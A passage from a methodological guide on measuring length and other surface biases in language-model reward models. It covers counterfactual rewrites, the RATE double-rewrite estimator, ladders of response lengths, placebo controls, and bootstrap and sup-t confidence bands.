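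Rules can also remove text. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a training method that gives less weight to preference pairs whose ranking depends on surface features. For ordinary conversation, the rules delete repeated sentences, closing summaries, filler phrases, headings and bullets. For maths, they keep all equations, numbers and reasoning steps, and for code, they leave the code blocks alone and trim the prose around them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may still remove something useful or leave part of the surface feature in place. A response with no filler also can't be shortened by deleting filler.

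Most studies use language models to write the pairs because they can produce fluent text at almost any length, but unintended changes are easy to find. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the longer version of a short reply about a musician's albums was supposed only to repeat existing points. It also adds that the albums show the musician's "enduring popularity and influence", and changes "You're right" to "You're absolutely correct", so it makes an extra claim and is more flattering. Rewriting each response twice, as Reber and colleagues do, can offset some of these changes.

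An advantage of compressing a long answer into shorter versions is that the tester knows in advance every fact that could appear. However, an 800-word answer full of useful material can't be cut to 50 words without losing content. The versions then differ in detail rather than padding, and a score that rises with length may be correct. Compression is suitable for testing padding only if the long answer was padded to begin with.

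Sampling avoids editing. For each maths problem, *One Bias After Another* had a language model produce 100 solutions, checked the answers, and drew one correct and one incorrect solution. The two groups had similar average lengths, 171 and 184 words. But if a tester picks long and short answers from such a sample, the long ones probably contain more, which is the same problem as with the scatter plot. Matching is more useful for keeping length steady while something else varies. *SERL* (2025), a method for training language models, compares only responses whose lengths are close enough, with an adjustable limit.

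Even a one-word edit can force other changes in a sentence. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tests for gender bias by changing the pronoun in a sentence. In 34 of 240 pairs, switching to singular "they" also changed "was" to "were", and one reward model scored the neutral version above the female one more often in those pairs than in the rest.

### Kim and colleagues' pairs and the flip rule

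At the AAAI conference in 2026, Kim and colleagues presented the most detailed published procedure for separating length from content. They began with 699,000 labelled comparisons from seven sources. They kept those in which the preferred response was longer and the two responses fell into different length bins, but excluded pairs four bins apart. This left 225,358 comparisons, from which they drew 50,000 at random.

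GPT-4o-mini then wrote two kinds of variant. A content-fixed variant keeps the meaning of a response but matches the length of the competing response. The model adjusted the length by adding or removing filler, redundant expressions and repeated points, by paraphrasing, or by changing the format. A length-fixed variant stays in the same length bin but changes the content, for example by removing necessary details or replacing facts. In the reply about the musician, the model changed a fourth studio album to a fifth and the 1970s to the 1980s. The procedure produced about 474,000 content-fixed pairs and 471,000 length-fixed pairs.

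The five bins cover responses of 1 to 41 tokens, 41 to 98, 98 to 204, 204 to 377, and 377 to 5,220. Kim and colleagues treat responses in the same bin as equally long, which makes the length check automatic but crude. Responses of 210 and 370 tokens count as equal in length, while responses of 200 and 210 tokens count as different.

To check the content, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether two responses mean the same thing. They labelled every content-fixed pair as equivalent and every length-fixed pair as different, then used the classifier to filter those same pairs, with a probability cutoff of 0.5. It removed under 1% of the content-fixed pairs and about 1% of the length-fixed ones. These low rates don't establish that the pairs are good, because the labels came from the instruction given to GPT-4o-mini, not from anyone reading the responses. If the filler edits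 regularly added a small new claim, the classifier would have learned to treat such pairs as equivalent. Its input was also limited to 512 tokens for the prompt and both responses together, so it could not check the ends of long responses. A filter like this can catch edits that are unusual for their type, but it can't show that the typical edit preserves meaning.

The diagnosis is based on preference flips. Suppose a reward model scores response A above response B. Kim and colleagues replace A with each of its K content-fixed variants, and then B with each of its K variants, and count how often the ranking reverses:

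F(A,B) = number of reversed rankings / number of comparisons

They flagged a pair as length-biased if F was above 0.5, which was true of 23,651 of the 49,861 pairs (47.43%). At this stage, they discarded the original human labels and started from the reward model's ranking. They then used the flagged pairs to retrain reward models.

Kim and colleagues selected only pairs in which people preferred the longer response, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all preferences that depend on length. The sample leaves out the cases in which length bias causes an outright error, where people preferred the shorter response and the reward model chose the longer one. The formula also counts flips in both directions. Kim and colleagues interpret a flip as length bias when the model first preferred the longer response, but if it first preferred the shorter one, a flip could just as well indicate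 a penalty on length.

The flip rule's result also depends on the size of the original lead, not just the size of the effect. If a reward model adds 0.5 points to the longer response in every pair, equalising the lengths would reverse a lead of 0.3 but not a lead of 2. The rule would flag only the first pair, although the bias is the same in both. The reward difference used in a sensitivity curve would be 0.5 for each pair.

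This may also explain why the flip ratios cluster near 0 and near 1, with few pairs in between. All the variants of a pair are tested against the same original lead, and almost any rewrite will overturn a small lead, while almost none will overturn a large one. Two clusters could therefore appear even if length affected every pair equally. Kim and colleagues take the clusters as a sign that some preferences are robust and others are structurally biased, and cite them in support of their cutoff.

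Some flips probably come from lost content. The selection allows pairs up to three bins apart, so GPT-4o-mini might have had to fit a 400-token response into fewer than 98 tokens, and few informative answers can be cut that much without losing content. The instructions were also inconsistent, because they specified both a token range and a 40% change, and cutting 400 tokens by 40% leaves 240. The paper also says that OpenLLaMA-3B did the scoring, but it uses the same name for the base language model before any preference training. If the scores did come from the base model, many flips may be close to random. Measuring how often flips occur after rewrites that keep the length unchanged would show how much of the 47.43% comes from rewriting alone.

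These problems mainly affect the flip rule. A tester can still usefully build both kinds of variant and measure score differences instead of reversals. The content-fixed variants show whether length changes the score when it shouldn't, and the length-fixed ones show whether the score still drops when the content gets worse.

### Contrastive variants along named attributes

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, edit responses to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. They change each response along 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. They call an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. The share of comparisons in which editing an attribute reverses the preference measures the model's sensitivity to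 that attribute.

GPT-4o first lists the words in a response that are relevant to each attribute. It then rewrites the response once per attribute, changing mainly those words. Every edit makes the preferred response worse or the rejected response better. Jiang and colleagues wanted variants that were grammatical, close to the original and different from one another.

They also tested how tightly to constrain the edits. On data about harmful requests, allowing changes only at the listed words gave an average edit distance of 0.48, and they found reversing edits for both responses in 49% of comparisons. Centring the changes on the listed words, but not limiting them to those words, gave 0.65 and 68%. Removing the constraint entirely gave 0.81 and 64%, so it changed the responses more without producing more reversals. The same technique can be used to build ladders, since marking the relevant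 words first limits how much else the rewriting model changes.

Other parts of the procedure are less suitable for a ladder. The prompt for GPT-4o includes both responses and their scores, and asks for a change in meaning that makes the edited response better or worse than the other. An edit for clarity may therefore improve the facts as well. The definition of verbosity combines the amount of relevant detail with whether the response is too long, and a length test has to separate these. Each attribute also gets only one edit, in one direction. To build a ladder, the tester would need to specify several strengths of the same attribute and leave out any instruction to change the overall quality.

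In one follow-up test, Jiang and colleagues used pairs that differ almost only in politeness. They noticed that GPT-4o often made replies such as "What do you mean?" less polite by inserting "the hell". They collected 110 of these pairs and counted how often each reward model scored the rude version higher. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did so 75% of the time, two smaller ones 51% and 56%, and two models with 8 billion parameters 30% and 15%. Because the edit is so small, few other differences between the replies could explain the scores.

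### Checking the ladders and discarding failures

The first check is whether each version reached its target level. A script can count the words and reject any version that is more than, say, 10% off. It should also reject empty and unchanged versions, as Liu and colleagues do.

Checking that the meaning has survived is harder. Liu and colleagues require a minimum overlap in tokens between the original and the edited response: 55% in general, 75% for code and 85% for maths. Overlap is easy to compute, but it does not suit ladders with large steps. If it means the share of the original's tokens that remain, then a response cut in half cannot score above 50%, even when the deleted half was pure repetition. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence but barely changes the overlap. It is safer to list the claims in the reference version and compare every other version with that list.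 In a padding ladder the list must stay the same, and in a ladder of new facts each level should add the planned facts and lose none. A language model can make the comparison, preferably not the one that wrote the versions.

Correctness needs a separate check because an edited response can stay on topic and still become wrong. Liu and colleagues require every number in a maths or code response to still appear after the edit. The rewriting instruction for the long solutions in *One Bias After Another* requires the final answer to stay the same, but a longer derivation has more places for a faulty step. If a reward model gives a lower score because of such a step, the drop will look like a penalty for length.

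Awkward writing can lower a score by itself. To check for this, readers or a language model can rate the grammar and flow of each version without knowing its level. If the ratings fall steadily along the ladder, the curve shows the effect of awkwardness as well as length. Some decline is unavoidable in a ladder built by repetition, as in the 60-word answer about thunder, and the tester should report it.

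People should then read a sample of the pairs and say whether either version contains anything the other lacks, whether either contains a mistake, and what has changed besides the intended attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people which response they preferred, collecting three judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute. Those preferences help to set the expected curve, but they don't show whether the two responses differ in only one way. Even if readers find no fault in 100 randomly chosen ladders, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. It makes sense to read extra versions from the two ends of the ladder, where the edits are largest.

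When a version fails, the tester can regenerate it up to a fixed number of times. If it keeps failing, the simplest solution is to discard the whole ladder, so that every point on the curve represents the same prompts. Liu and colleagues instead set a response's sensitivity to zero if it has no valid edited version. This is cautious in training because it leaves the example at full weight, but in a measurement it would make the curve flatter.

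The tester must not use the reward model's scores to decide what to discard. When Kim and colleagues built their training data, they kept only the content-fixed pairs that had produced a flip, about 199,000 of 473,000. A curve drawn from pairs selected this way would exaggerate the bias. The tester should also report how many ladders failed for each type of prompt, because if half of the poems drop out but only a tenth of the tutorials, the curve mostly describes tutorials.

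## Correcting for unintended changes made by rewriting

Someone reading a ladder will usually notice an added claim. Corrected spelling is easier to overlook, and it can move the score more than the attribute under test. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews. They scrambled letters in some of the words, only in the reviews that started with a vowel. They then tested whether a reward model's score depends on a review starting with a vowel, which should make no difference.

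One of these reviews began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When asked to change only the opening letter, GPT-4o returned "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and also corrected the rest of the spelling. The score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. GPT-4o then put the vowel back, and the resulting version, "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", also scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect on the score. Comparing only the original and the first rewrite would make an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, enough to move a Bradley-Terry probability from 50% to 88%.

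### Comparing two rewrites

Reber and colleagues presented the method at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, under the name RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). It applies to attributes with two values, present or absent. For each response y:

1. A language model rewrites y to the opposite value and changes nothing else, as far as it can. Call the result y′.
2. The model rewrites y′ back to the value that y had. Call this result y″.
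3. The reward model scores y′ and y″. The score of y itself plays no part.

The estimated effect d is the score of the rewrite with the attribute minus the score of the rewrite without it:

- if y had the attribute, d = R(x,y″) − R(x,y′)
- if y lacked the attribute, d = R(x,y′) − R(x,y″)

The mean of d over responses that originally had the attribute estimates the average treatment effect on the treated, and the mean over the other responses estimates the effect on the untreated. The overall average treatment effect is the mean of the two, weighted by the number of responses in each group. For length, the effect on the treated is how much score long answers would lose if they were short, and the effect on the untreated is how much short answers would gain if they were long. If the score levels off with length, short answers would gain more than long answers would lose.

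The second rewrite adds little to the cost. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the same protocol for their five habits of machine-written text, but only in one direction. They had a language model exaggerate a habit in a response and then remove it, and they compared the two rewrites.

### Why the errors cancel

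Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a response into three groups. W is the attribute being tested. Z covers properties that rewriting does not change, such as the topic and the language. ξ (xi) covers properties that rewriting may change by accident, such as spelling and punctuation. They then make two assumptions.

The reward is additive, R = A(x,W,Z) + B(x,ξ), so a response gains or loses the same number of points for its spelling whether or not it has the attribute.

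Each rewrite draws a new set of side effects, ξ, from a distribution that depends only on the rewriting method, not on the direction of the rewrite or the state of the text beforehand.

Write b for the average of B(x,ξ) after a rewrite. For a response that had the attribute, the expected value of d is then

[A(x,1,Z) + b] − [A(x,0,Z) + b] = A(x,1,Z) − A(x,0,Z)

The side effects appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that all three averages are unbiased under these assumptions, provided that the rewards are bounded, the responses are an independent random sample, and both groups occur. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

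The same algebra gives the error when a tester compares the original with a single rewrite. Let g be the average gain from tidying, meaning b minus the value of B for the original text. The estimate is too low by g for responses that had the attribute and too high by g for those that lacked it. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are equally large and equally untidy, but not in the film reviews, where only the reviews starting with a vowel had scrambled words.

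The assumption that each rewrite draws a new ξ for the whole text is stricter than necessary. The side effects cancel as long as they change the score by the same amount, on average, after the first rewrite and after the second. In another of the film reviews, GPT-4o reworked the first sentence but left misspellings such as "puprosefully" in both rewrites, so it did not draw a new ξ for the whole text. The surviving misspellings lowered both scores equally, and the two rewrites scored 0.0618 and 0.0620 on another reward model, ArmoRM, against 0.0520 for the original. The cancellation fails if the second rewrite corrects errors that the first one missed.

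Additivity can also fail. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for bullet points in a long answer and none in a short one, and the rewriter puts bullet points in every answer. Both rewrites then have bullet points, but only the long one's score rises by 0.3, and d includes that increase in the effect of length.

### What the experiments found

In the full version of the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues gradually raised the share of misspelled words in the reviews that started with a vowel. The naive estimate of the vowel's effect, which compares the average scores of the two groups of reviews, became more and more negative. So did the estimate from single rewrites. The estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

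The single rewrite did better in the experiment with the sentiment classifier. Its estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward as the correlation between length and positive reviews grew, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift. (The group sizes that Reber and colleagues list add up to 9,148 reviews, not the 9,374 they state.)

A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness, which ought to raise the score, on ArmoRM using 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a data set with human ratings. Reber and colleagues made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex as well. The naive estimate rose with this correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed positive and nearly constant. The experiment shows that the method is stable, but it can't show that the estimate is correct because the true size of the effect is unknown.

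On ArmoRM and two other public reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. The company NCSOFT built one of these models to correct several biases of another, FsfairX, including its length bias. Double rewriting suggests that the correction reduced the length bias by less than the naive comparison implies, and that it may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

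Reber and colleagues report these effects as a chart, but they also print scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. Averaging these scores gives the following effects of being longer, on ArmoRM's scale, where the eight originals score between 0.08 and 0.14:

| Comparison | Four short originals | Four long originals | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
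| Original against one rewrite | +0.029 | +0.009 | +0.019 |
| Two rewrites against each other | +0.004 | 0.000 | +0.002 |

The longer version scored higher in all eight comparisons with the original, but in only five of the eight between rewrites. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from the rewriting.

The small effects also depend on what GPT-4o does when told to make an answer longer. When it lengthened an ELI5 answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching, it made the same points in more words and added almost no information. Part of the gap between the naive and the double-rewrite estimates may therefore reflect the difference between padding and detail. A near-zero effect from double rewriting is good evidence that a reward model doesn't favor GPT-4o's kind of padding, but we can infer little from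 it about how the model scores useful detail.

### From two values to a ladder

Reber and colleagues treat length as either longer or shorter, with no target word count. The answer about stretching went from about 70 words to about 115, then to about 55 when GPT-4o was supposed to reverse the change. A sensitivity curve needs fixed levels, so the procedure below extends the published double rewrite to provide them. This extension has not been tested experimentally.

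The principle is that every version in the ladder, including the one at the reference level, should be the product of the same number of rewrites. Suppose the reference level is an untouched 200-word original, tidying is worth 0.6 points, and length has no effect. The curve would be zero at 200 words and +0.6 at every other level. There is no second group of responses to offset the error, as there is in the average over two values. Designs differ in how many rewrites lie behind each version:

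| Design | Rewrites behind each version | Error that remains in the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original as the reference and rewrite it to the other levels | 0 at the reference level, 1 elsewhere | The gain from tidying, at every level except the reference |
| Rewrite step by step, from 100 words to 200, then 400, then 800 | One more at each level | Changes that build up along the ladder |
| Rewrite the original to every level | 1 | The version nearest the original's length may be almost a copy |
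| Rewrite the original to a base version, then the base to every level | 2 | Side effects that depend on the size of the step |

Rewriting step by step is risky because errors accumulate. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate texts from English into other languages and back, up to 100 times. In one news report, two trips through Thai turned a lorry's "load of slabs" into a single stone slab and a wrecked car into a damaged one. By the tenth trip, the lorry had become a bus. A lower temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, and a more restrictive prompt both reduced the distortion.

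Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts through 50 successive rewrites. After many rewrites, the texts often differed in length, tone and difficulty from those rewritten once. Open-ended instructions made the texts converge on a common form more strongly than narrow ones did. The models were small or are now old, so newer ones may drift less, but there is still no benefit in building a ladder through a long chain of rewrites.

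A difference of even one rewrite could also bias the comparison. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased sentences 15 times in a row. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one two steps earlier, so the odd and even passes settled into two distinct wordings. On a scale where 1 means that every paraphrase is identical to the one two steps before, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and the least regular model 0.60. The paper didn't test whether reward models prefer one of the two wordings. If reward models do, comparing a first rewrite with a second one, as RATE does, would include that preference in the estimate. A ladder in which every version has gone through two rewrites avoids this problem.

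The procedure for length is as follows.

1. Choose the levels, the reference level and the length of the base version before rewriting anything. To test padding, make the base shorter than the lowest level, so that every version in the ladder is an expansion. To test detail, make it longer than the highest level, so that every version is a cut.
2. Have the language model rewrite each original to the base length. For a padding ladder, reject prompts whose answer does not fit into a text that short.
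3. Have the same model rewrite the base version separately to every level, including the reference level. Use the same temperature and the same instruction each time, apart from the target number of words.
4. Check the lengths and the claims in each version, and discard the whole ladder if one version keeps failing.
5. Score the final versions and subtract the score at the reference level. The original and the base version stay out of the curve, but keep their scores for the checks below.

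Wording the rewriting instruction takes some trial and error. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so Reber and colleagues explicitly told it not to answer.

If h is the base version of the response to prompt x, the reward difference at level l is

D(l) = R(x, Re(h,l)) − R(x, Re(h,ref))

where Re(h,l) is the rewrite of h to level l. Under the two assumptions, the side effects cancel at each level just as they do with two values. The base version has a further advantage, because whatever content disappears in the first rewrite is missing from every version. The price is that the curve describes responses that a language model has rewritten twice, which may be tidier and blander than those the reward model will score in use.

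However, some rewrites change a response more than others, even when every response is rewritten the same number of times. Expanding 50 words to 800 gives the rewriting model many more chances to change the tone or add a claim than expanding 50 words to 100. If those changes affect the score, their effect will look like an effect of length.

### Checking the assumptions for length

The assumptions are less likely to hold for length than for whether a response starts with a vowel. Shortening a response usually removes content and lengthening it usually adds some, so the side effects may well depend on the direction of the rewrite.

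A pair of rewrites from HelpSteer shows how double rewriting can badly underestimate an effect. A user had asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response listed five. Told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Told to make that helpful again, it wrote a friendlier introduction but still listed no songs. The scores were 0.102 for the original, 0.059 for the first rewrite and 0.068 for the second. Double rewriting therefore gives an estimate of 0.009 for the effect of helpfulness, while comparing the first rewrite with the original gives 0.043, which is surely closer to the truth. The same problem arises when a model cuts an 800-word answer to 100 words and then has to lengthen it, because the second rewrite is based only on the short version.

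#### Round trips

A round trip rewrites a response to another length and then back to its original length, so any change in score comes from the rewriting. Reber and colleagues thank Nikolaos Ignatiadis for suggesting rewrites of rewrites as a test of whether the first rewrite was a perfect counterfactual.

In the eight ELI5 examples, the scores of the four short answers rose by an average of 0.025 points after they were lengthened and then shortened again. The scores of the four long answers fell by 0.009 after they were shortened and then lengthened again. The long answers may have fared worse because they lost detail, or because the short originals were untidier and gained more from rewriting.

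A change in score after one round trip is a reason to keep the original out of the curve, but it doesn't show that the correction fails. Two further comparisons test the correction directly:

- Send the response on a second round trip. If the score changes again, the side effects have not settled, and versions with different numbers of rewrites are not comparable.
- Produce the same level from a shorter base and from a longer one, for example 400 words from 100 and from 800. Both versions have 400 words and two rewrites behind them. If their average scores differ, the direction of the rewrite matters.

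The second comparison matters more for length. A difference larger than the tolerance τ means the curve depends on how the tester built the ladder. The tester can then compare the claims in the two versions to see whether lost content caused the difference. If it did, the tester should report separate curves for expansion and for cutting, because averaging them would mix the effects of padding and detail.

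#### A placebo attribute

A placebo attribute is one that should not affect the score, so varying it with the same rewriting procedure should produce a flat curve. The opening vowel is one example, but changing it takes only a small edit, whereas a length ladder replaces or adds most of the text.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why the size of an edit matters, though it tested language models answering medical questions rather than reward models. Changing the patient's gender altered the answer in 14.9% of 919 cases, and paraphrasing a single sentence altered it in 14.1%, so the first figure alone could be mistaken for a gender bias. Larger paraphrases had larger effects. When the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of cases in which one model changed its answer on whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. Yang and colleagues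 therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. Of 120 comparisons from an earlier study of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 showed a larger effect than the matched paraphrase.

Yang and colleagues mostly counted changes in either direction, whereas a sensitivity curve averages positive and negative differences. Random score changes caused by wording therefore tend to cancel out over many prompts and only make the curve less precise. Tidying is a bigger problem because it usually shifts the score in the same direction. To measure this effect, the tester can have the base version rewritten several times at the same length, with a larger share of the words replaced each time. If the score rises as more words are replaced, tidying probably also causes some of the rise in the length curve.

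Epidemiologists call such tests negative controls and have described their limits. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, the control must be subject to the same source of bias as the variable of interest. A paraphrase of unchanged length is tidied like the responses in a length ladder, but it need not lose or add content, so a flat placebo curve can't rule out errors from lost or added content. *Negative controls* adds that two opposing biases can produce a result near zero. For example, better spelling might raise the score enough to hide the drop from a lost fact. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (2024) makes the more general point that an informative placebo test needs extra assumptions, which can be strong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may also change the meaning by accident. The placebo curve can then move even if tidying has no effect.

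The procedure should also detect a real effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller of two models changed its answer in 87% of cases. An equivalent positive control for a reward model is a graded series of factual errors. The tester should insert the errors after the last rewrite, because a rewriting model that corrects spelling without being asked may also correct the facts.

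#### A second rewriter

If two rewriters with different habits produce the same curve, neither one's habits are likely to explain it. Agreement is weaker evidence if both rewriters are language models, because they may tidy a text in much the same way and introduce the same error into both curves. When Wang and colleagues alternated among four models from three developers, the paraphrases still settled into the same two-step cycle.

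Editing by rule is a more independent check. The deletion rules of Liu and colleagues leave the remaining sentences unchanged, so they can't improve the spelling or the tone, and they are enough to test one part of the ladder. The tester removes the padding from each padded response once by rule and once with the language model, and doesn't rewrite the rule-edited versions. If padding raises the score by 0.4 points on the language model's ladder but by 0.1 with the rules over the same range of lengths, most of the 0.4 probably comes from the rewriter.

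## Computing the curve and its margin of error

The finished ladders produce a table of scores, with one row per prompt and one column per level. The tester turns this table into a curve in five steps.

1. Score every version together with its prompt, in the input format that the reward model's developers specify.
2. In each row, subtract the score at the reference level from every score, so that the reference column becomes zero.
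3. Average each column. These averages are S(l).
4. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table. Keep each row whole, and average the columns again. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages in a column is the confidence interval for that level.
5. Plot the averages and their intervals over thin lines for the individual prompts. If the length doubles from one level to the next, space the levels evenly on the axis.

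Step 4 is a bootstrap. It estimates how much the curve would change with a different sample of similar prompts.

The following result is invented. It comes from a length ladder with 144 prompts and a reference level of 100 words.

| | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words | 800 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward difference S(l) | −0.9 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Preference probability σ(S(l)) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

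Suppose the 144 differences at 200 words have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error of the mean is 1.2/√144 = 0.1, so the 95% interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or about 0.40 to 0.80. This corresponds to preference probabilities of 0.60 to 0.69. The interval for the score difference excludes zero, but whether an effect of this size is a fault depends on the tolerance.

The second row of the table shows the mean difference converted into a probability, which is 0.65 at 200 words. Converting each prompt's difference first and then averaging gives about 0.61 if the differences follow a normal distribution, because the sigmoid flattens out for large differences. The win rate would be 69%, because even a lead of 0.01 counts as a full win. All three measures are legitimate, but the tester has to say which one the plot shows.

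### The precision of each point

Subtracting within each prompt removes the unknown f(x), and it also makes the estimate more precise. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and two versions of the same response usually have closely related scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences for this reason when two language models answer the same questions. Suppose that raw scores in the example have a standard deviation of 3 at both 100 and 200 words. A tester who compared the two column averages as if they came from unrelated prompts would get a standard error of 0.35. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take 1,800 prompts instead of 144.

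The standard error formula assumes that the rows are independent. That assumption fails if the tester builds ladders from three responses to each prompt, or writes twenty prompts from one template. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the standard error that allows for this grouping was 3.05 times the naive one. For a set of maths questions translated into several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

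The remedy is to resample the largest group that shares material. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. For ladders, that means drawing a prompt together with all its responses, rewrites and levels. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula is enough. The bootstrap is still convenient here because the same 10,000 resamples also give intervals for a slope, the position of a peak or the difference between any two levels.

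Random variation in the rewriting also widens the intervals. Miller splits the variance of an average into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. Repeated sampling can reduce the second part. In the example, the variance of 1.44 might consist of 0.96 from real differences between prompts and 0.48 from random variation in the rewriting. Writing every ladder twice and averaging the scores would lower the variance to 1.20 and the standard error to 0.091. Writing ladders for 144 new prompts would take the same effort and lower the standard error to 0.071, so it is the better choice unless suitable prompts are scarce.

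### A band for the whole curve

Each interval in step 4 has a 95% chance of containing the true value at its own level, but the chance that all of them do is lower. In *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), which deals with experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time, ordinary 95% intervals covered the whole response curve only 63% to 68% of the time for curves with a horizon of eight steps.

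*Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (Zivich, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to widen the intervals. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted error rate by the number of estimates. For the example's four non-reference levels, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.50. The resulting intervals are wider than necessary when the estimates are correlated, and points on a sensitivity curve are correlated because they all subtract the same reference scores. If the reference versions happen to score low in this sample, every other point moves up.

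The sup-t method takes that correlation into account. For each bootstrap resample, the tester divides the deviation at every level by that level's standard error and keeps the largest absolute value:

T = max over l of |S*(l) − S(l)| / SE(l)

Here S* is the curve from the resample. The new multiplier c is the 95th percentile of T across all resamples, and the band is S(l) ± c · SE(l). The calculation excludes the reference level because its standard error is zero. If c were 2.3 in the example, the interval at 200 words would widen to 0.37–0.83.

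Zivich and colleagues tried both methods on data from a trial of HIV drugs. With four parameters, Bonferroni widened the ordinary intervals by 27% and sup-t widened them by 17%. The two methods differed more when they plotted the treatment's effect against patients' initial immune cell counts. For the same curve, the Bonferroni multiplier rose from 3.29 with 50 plotted points to 4.06 with 1,000, while the sup-t multiplier stayed at about 2.80. They recommend sup-t bands for dose-response curves and other functions. An ordinary interval is enough if the tester decided in advance to look at only one level.

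Comparing two levels requires a separate calculation, because their intervals can overlap even when the mean difference in score is clearly above zero. To find out whether the score still rises between 400 and 800 words, the tester subtracts the 400-word score from the 800-word score for each prompt, then computes the mean of these differences and its standard error.

### The individual prompts

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced a plot for prediction models that can use the same subtraction. Each case has its own line, which shows how the prediction changes as one input varies. Subtracting each case's prediction at a base value "pinches" all the lines together there. They developed the plot because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as in the earlier case of hard and simple questions. In one simulation, an input had a slope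 of 5 for half of the cases and −5 for the other half, so the line of average predictions was almost flat.

A similar cancellation occurs in reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compared scores for sentences that match a stereotype with scores for sentences that contradict it. For Skywork-8B, a widely used model, the log-odds of preferring the contradicting sentence were −0.04 overall, which looks neutral, but they were −0.56 for gender, −0.32 for profession, +0.29 for race and +0.42 for religion.

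With 144 prompts, the lines are hard to tell apart, so it helps to draw a random thirty of them or color them by prompt type. Goldstein and colleagues plotted predicted house prices in Boston against the age of the houses. The average line fell slightly with age, but coloring the lines by number of rooms showed that age tended to raise the predicted price in districts with larger homes and lower it in the others.

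For a prediction model with fixed inputs, lines that diverge after pinching show that the effect differs between cases. In a response ladder, the lines may also diverge because the rewrites changed different things besides length for different prompts. To check, the tester can write a few of the unusual ladders again. If a prompt's line keeps its shape, length probably does affect the reward model's score differently for that prompt.

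### Choosing the unit

Reward models differ in the scale of their scores as well as in behavior. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* measured how far the scores of sentences about an occupation changed when "he" became "she". The average size of the change was 26.975 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. According to the paper, training leaves the scale of the scores arbitrary, so the ratio of more than 10,000 to 1 does not measure a difference in bias. For the same reason, a length curve that reaches +1.0 on one reward model and +0.1 on another does not show that the first has the stronger length bias.

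Four units are reasonable for the height of the curve, and the table gives the +0.6 at 200 words in each. Its third and fourth rows use two more invented figures: the scores of ordinary responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5, and correct answers score 2.4 points above wrong ones on average.

| Unit | Calculation | Result | Comparable between reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
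| Raw score | None | +0.6 | No |
| Preference probability | σ(0.6) | 0.65 | Only if both models' probabilities match human choices |
| Standard deviations | 0.6 / 1.5 | 0.40 | Yes, if both score the same responses |
| Share of the quality gap | 0.6 / 2.4 | 25% | Yes, if both score the same good and bad answers |

Raw scores are the right unit for a developer who has already chosen a reward model and a value of β, because training depends on raw score differences.

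Preference probabilities are easy to read, but they are accurate only if a lead of 1 corresponds to 73% of choices. ArmoRM's scores for the eight ELI5 answers mentioned earlier ran from 0.08 to 0.14. The sigmoid converts even the difference between the lowest and highest scores to a probability of about 0.51, so almost any curve for this model would appear to show no preference. The tester can correct the scale by finding the divisor t for which σ(difference/t) best fits a set of human choices.

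*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* avoids the problem by counting only which version scores higher, so its results don't depend on the scale of the scores. But like any win rate, the count ignores how much higher the winning version scores.

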